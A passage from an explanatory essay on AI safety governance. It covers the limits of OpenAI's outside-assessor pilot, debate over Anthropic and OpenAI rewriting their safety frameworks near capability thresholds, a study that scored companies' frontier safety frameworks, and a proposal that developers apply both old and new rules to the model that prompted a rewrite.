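OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not comparable to an employee's.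 But the pilot gives outsiders a chance to examine how OpenAI produces its safety evidence, which they could not do from published scores alone.

### Rewriting the rules near a threshold

A developer can also change the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI decided to rewrite their frameworks in 2026, as their models neared a threshold. Critics see such changes as a retreat from promises that had become burdensome, while supporters say they reflect lessons from experience.

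In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, a critic of the new policy, argues that Anthropic's old safety levels were meant to force the company to take costly precautions or admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself that its argument is strong if a release matters enough to it.

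The case for changing rules as developers learn more is that they understand a danger best when they get close to it. A rule from 2023 may depend on a test that no longer works, and following it could create a false sense of safety. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky thinks it is an advantage that the new risk reports can't block a release automatically, because this makes them more likely to be honest and complete. Goodhart's law supports him, since staff have less reason to slant a report when less depends on it. But a report protects people only if someone with the power to stop a release acts on it.

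The timing of a rewrite is weak evidence of whether a developer is learning or retreating, because either could lead it to change the rules near a threshold. The reasons for each change are more informative. Anthropic's move away from preset tests looks largely like learning, because the tests were becoming outdated. Its decision to drop its promise to keep risk at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did looks more like a retreat, because Anthropic justified it by citing competition and no discovery about how to test models required it.

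*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, with results from 8% to 34%. It found that some commitments had weakened with no clear justification, and argued that without change logs, observers can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weaker standards. The scores measure what companies write, so a company could raise its own by adding promises that it doesn't keep.

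A change log would be more useful if the developer also applied both the old and new rules to the model that prompted the rewrite. If the old rules would have blocked its release and the new ones allow it, the developer would have to explain which new evidence justified the difference. This would take little extra work if the old tests still exist. If those tests no longer work, the developer could ask an outside assessor to confirm this before dropping them.
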